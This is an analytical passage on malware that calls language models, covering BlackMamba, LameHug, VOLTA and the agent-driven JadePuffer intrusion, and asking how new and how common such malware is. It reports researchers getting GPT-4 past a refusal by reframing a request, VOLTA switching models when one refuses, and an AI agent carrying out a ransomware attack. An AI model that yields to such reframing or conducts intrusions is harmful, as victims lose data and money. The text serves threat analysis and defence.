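Malware authors have hidden code from scanners for decades. A downloader is a small program that fetches the harmful part from the attacker's server. Polymorphic malware changes its appearance from copy to copy, for example by encrypting itself with a new key each time, but does the same thing. Kevin Henson, a malware analyst at IBM, raised this objection to BlackMamba in an article Kosinski wrote for the company in about 2024, saying that defenders had already dealt with malware that hid in memory and varied its code.

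A model can write a new routine to suit a computer the malware's author has never seen, whereas a polymorphic program can only produce new versions of a routine its author wrote. The model can also do this without the attacker running a server. That is arguably a difference in kind, but few of the known programs make much use of it. LameHug's fixed prompts asked for commands that its authors could have put in the file. QuietVault comes closer, because it has an AI tool search the victim's folders for valuable files. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware*, from December 2025, describes this as more intelligent than traditional pattern-matching. But the report also mentions that the prompt names the cryptocurrency wallets to look for, and an ordinary script could search for those names too.

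The prompt stays in the file as a fixed pattern, often with an API key beside it. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* raises the possibility that malware authors will move the model to their own command-and-control servers, which would keep the key out of the file. The program on the victim's machine would then take orders from an attacker's server, as malware has done for decades, and would no longer call a model itself. Calling a model puts a program in the category but also makes it easier to find. An author who moves that call to a server more or less takes the program out of the category.

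Red Hot Cyber also mentions an effect on attribution. Analysts often link malware to a group through habits in its code, and code written by a model won't have those habits. The prompts will still show them if people wrote them. Traces in the file also led Talos to the developer of CLOSEDQUORUM.

### Traffic that looks ordinary

The researchers are right that a request to a model is hard to tell from legitimate traffic, because encryption hides the prompt from most network monitoring. But attackers don't need a model for this. Malware has long used popular services such as Telegram for the same reason, and Akamai found a program that hid its malicious traffic among what looked like requests to an LLM's API. The disguise didn't protect the file itself, which VirusTotal already marked as malicious and which matched several YARA rules.

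The company hosting the model can also read the attacker's requests and close the account, a risk that an attacker with a private server avoids. Whether this risk outweighs the camouflage depends on how closely the company monitors its users.

### Whether the code works

Code that a model writes during an attack has to work without anyone checking it. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the model that MalTerminal uses. The security company first asked both models for a script that would insert itself into a Windows system process and shut down security software. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied, but GPT-4 refused until the researchers reframed the request.

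They then asked for code to recognise a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind analysts use to study malware safely. A script passed only if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

| Where the script ran | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| VMware virtual machine | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Amazon virtual desktop | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Physical computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

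The good scores on the physical computer mean little, because a script that always answered "not virtual" would get 20 out of 20 there and zero in the other two rows. The results for virtual machines are more informative, and neither model was reliable on those.

Errors also compound over an attack. If an attack needs three pieces of generated code and each works half the time, independently, all three work in one run out of eight. At 90% each, they all work in about 73% of runs. GPT-5 reached 90% in Netskope's preliminary test, succeeding in 18 of 20 attempts on the Amazon desktop, where GPT-4 had succeeded in three. However, GPT-5 was harder to misuse. When the researchers asked for the process-insertion script, it wrote a "safer" version that didn't do what they wanted. Unreliable code was a fair objection to MalTerminal's design in 2023, but the objection had weakened by late 2025, and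 GPT-5 is now an old model.

Working code still has to get past behavioural detection. Ben Shipley, another of the IBM analysts in Kosinski's article, says that malware written by AI "is still going to behave like malware". Behavioural detection misses some conventional malware, so LLM-enabled malware can still do harm, but escaping static signatures gets an attacker past only one of several defences.

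### The sceptics

Ruben Boonen, who leads the development of attack tools for IBM's security testers, told Kosinski that he had seen no demonstration of AI "enabling something that was not possible without it". He didn't think BlackMamba would have succeeded if his team had used it against a client. His view predates LameHug, and he acknowledged that better models might change it. His colleague Golo Mühr expected AI to become common in malware once it was common in software generally. If that happens, malware that calls a model may eventually be too broad a category to be much use to analysts, like malware that uses the internet.

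By December 2025, SentinelLABS had become more cautious. It wrote that it was not seeing "any fundamentally new category of attack or novel capability" in ransomware operators' use of models, and it warned against treating a few cases as a "revolutionary change in adversary tradecraft". The companion post had announced something close to such a change three months earlier. Both can be right, since a new type of program need not be a new type of attack, but the December report is hard to reconcile with a stronger reading of the earlier post. The report also calls MalTerminal a proof of concept and says that traces in the malware "strongly suggested" a security researcher or company had made it.

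Recorded Future reaches a similar view using a maturity scale for AI malware. Its five levels, Experimenting, Adopting, Optimizing, Transforming and Scaling, run from prototypes to campaigns that AI agents manage without human oversight. MalTerminal, PromptLock and PromptFlux are at Level 1, and LameHug and QuietVault are at Level 3. No case reaches Level 5, and the only one at Level 4 is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, though critics dispute how autonomous it was.

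The scale is a reasonable guide to how seriously attackers have taken AI, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the technique is new. MalTerminal and LameHug both request code or commands from a remote model, yet they are two levels apart, largely because a state-backed group used LameHug in an attack. PromptLock uses its model for at least as much as LameHug does, but it is rated Level 1 because it came from a university.

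#### Unit 42's count

Unit 42 has the most evidence on the sceptical side. Of the 405 samples, 12 (3%) had reached customers' machines. Its parent company's software raised alerts for all 12, and none "required a novel detection approach". Roughly 15 to 20 of the samples appeared in network records.

Many of the rest were clearly demonstrations. Some ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody can recover the money. Other programs attacked only the computer they ran on, or kept detailed logs that a real attacker would have turned off.

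The study is good evidence that public collections exaggerate how much AI-related malware is in use, but it is poor evidence about LLM-enabled malware, because none of the 12 appears to have been of that kind. Besides the seven FunkSec variants, they were a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations, a backdoor posing as a Dropbox installer, a password stealer, and a malicious component that Unit 42 included because it arrived alongside AI-themed lures. Unit 42 concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". That may be true of FunkSec, but the study can't show that it is true of kinds of malware that weren't among the 12.

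Several features of the design also make the 3% hard to interpret:

- Unit 42 accepted any sample with AI in its function, delivery or branding, including cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. A narrower collection would have given a different percentage.
- It looked for exact files by their hashes, which are fingerprints of a file's contents. A new build of the same malware has a new hash and wouldn't count.
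- The endpoint records cover only seven months, from December 2024, and stop more than a year before the study came out.
- The records come from customers of Palo Alto Networks, which sells the products whose success the study reports.

The figure of 12 in 405 therefore can't show that LLM-enabled malware was rare after mid-2025, or that existing tools would catch it. None of this suggests that such malware was common.

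### VOLTA

Some of the evidence on the other side is that attackers have started using such programs. Google's analysts saw malware of this kind in use in 2025 and called it "a new operational phase of AI abuse", a phrase that NYU Tandon quotes. The most interesting later example is VOLTA, which Talos found through CAIRN. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) described it on 31 October.

VOLTA is an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, login sessions, payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets. It also builds a profile of the victim, including a home address, employer and estimated birth year. According to The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026), it searches the victim's Gmail for receipts from shops and delivery services to confirm the address. VOLTA sends the profile to a model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests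 to many companies' models. The model returns a report that ranks the victim's assets by how easily a criminal could turn them into money and assesses how careful the victim is about security. The attacker receives the report over Telegram.

VOLTA uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by default. If that model refuses, VOLTA tries Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and then Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fetterman takes this as a sign that VOLTA's author expected refusals. Dependence on a supplier's willingness to help is one way malware that uses models differs from conventional malware. SentinelLABS had predicted in December 2025 that criminals would build tools to move requests between providers when a model refused.

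VOLTA gives little support to the original argument about signatures, however, because it doesn't use a model to generate code, and the code that steals the data is in the file. The model does work that a criminal would otherwise do by hand after the theft, which is what Fetterman considers new. By Boonen's standard this was already possible, because a person can read through stolen data and pick out the richest victims. But doing this by hand for thousands of victims would be expensive, especially when some of their documents are in languages the criminal doesn't read. VOLTA also wasn't the first stealer to use a model this way. *New Dolphin X Stealer Employs AI Profiling to Prioritize Targets* (Maundrill, 2026) had reported another in July.

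It is also unclear whether VOLTA belongs in the category. The model is central to what makes VOLTA unusual, but it is hardly a core component of the theft. Fetterman calls the AI layer "optional", and VOLTA sends a first batch of stolen data before it contacts any model. If all three models refused, the attacker would lose the ranking but still have the passwords.

Nobody has established that anyone used VOLTA against a victim. *VOLTA Malware Steals Gmail and Discord Sessions* (Dutta, 2026) reports, citing WIRED, that Talos did not track whether it was in use. The file is timestamped 17 August 2026 and its first recorded sighting was on 11 October, but neither date shows that it infected anyone. Some signs suggest that its developer meant to sell it. VOLTA's template has six slots that someone fills in for each build, for settings such as the Telegram channel and API keys. Dutta writes that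 Talos believes VOLTA is sold as a builder, a kit for making customised copies, but Talos's own wording, as The Hacker News quotes it, is conditional: "If VOLTA is indeed a commoditized malware".

Talos's advice to defenders has little to do with AI. Dutta reports that Talos suggests stopping Chrome from starting without a visible window unless a known developer program launches it, which is a familiar kind of behavioural detection.

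### Agents that carry out the attack

A rival view is that the important change is AI agents conducting intrusions themselves, rather than a change in malware. An agent here is a model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported in mid-2026 what it considers the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", carried out by an attacker it named JadePuffer.

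According to Ankura, a consulting firm, the agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications with language models. It collected passwords and keys, scanned the internal network and set up a way to keep its access. It then moved to a production database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the original tables and left a ransom note in a new one. When a login failed, it fixed the problem within seconds. Its code contained a running commentary in ordinary language, one of the signs that a model was involved.

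The attack did real damage but failed as extortion. The agent generated an encryption key and never stored or sent it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note seems to have come from public documentation, so a payment might not have reached the attacker either.

Sysdig's description of the operation as "driven end-to-end" by a model needs some qualification. Forkast notes that the database's administrator credentials came from an earlier, separate compromise. The Langflow flaw was also old; ManageEngine points out that the US cybersecurity agency had listed it as actively exploited in May 2025. Most of what is known about JadePuffer comes from Sysdig alone, as WatchGuard acknowledges in its *Ransomware* entry on the case.

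JadePuffer doesn't fit neatly into the researchers' five uses. Ankura and Forkast describe an agent that delivered code to the victim's servers. Neither mentions a program on those servers that called a model, so JadePuffer isn't LLM-enabled malware. The closest of the five uses is the "hacking sidekick", but that term suggests a person in charge with a model helping. ManageEngine reports that JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow server in July with ENCFORGE, a compiled ransomware program built to destroy AI models and training data. A static signature can recognise ENCFORGE as it would any compiled program, but the agent directing the attack may behave differently next time.

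Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, support the rival view with a larger dataset. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 across all the accounts. The group behind the espionage campaign that Recorded Future puts at Level 4 scored 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many attack techniques as its 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group differed from those accounts in how it had an agent link the techniques together.

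The score partly builds in that conclusion. One of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm, so an attacker who hands most of the work to an agent should score highly almost by definition. The dataset also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail. The counts are still informative, because writing malware was by far the more common use, and the researchers exclude it from their category.

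Agents seem to be a larger change than LLM-enabled malware. An agent can respond to what it finds throughout an attack, whereas LameHug and MalTerminal send hardcoded prompts. But the evidence so far comes from a few incidents, each known to the public mainly through one company's report.

### How the definition changes the count

Much of the disagreement about how common this malware is comes from people counting different things. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro require a model at the core of the program's operation. In introducing CAIRN, Fetterman counts malware that "functionally operationalizes, explicitly targets, or exploits AI systems". Unit 42 also accepts malware that uses AI only in its branding. Here is how eight examples come out if one applies each definition as written:

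| Example | Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro | Fetterman | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LameHug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PromptLock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VOLTA | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| SesameOp, which passed messages through OpenAI's service | No | Yes | Yes |
| FruitShell, which tries to mislead AI security tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| FunkSec, which a model probably helped to write | No | No | Yes |
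| A cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename | No | Probably not | Yes |
| **Total** | **3 or 4** | **6** | **8** |

Rubrik Zero Labs found more than 1,000 malicious programs on VirusTotal that call a model provider's API, but in some of them the AI feature is only bait to get people to install the malware. LameHug's image generator would count as bait too if the program hadn't also used a model to generate commands.

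Publications use similar names for different things. The Hacker News uses "LLM-embedded malware" for programs such as LameHug, which contacts a model over the internet. Recorded Future uses "LLM-Embedded" only for malware that carries its own model and runs it on the victim's machine, and it knew of no confirmed example. Two reports could therefore differ on whether embedded malware has been found, and both be correct.
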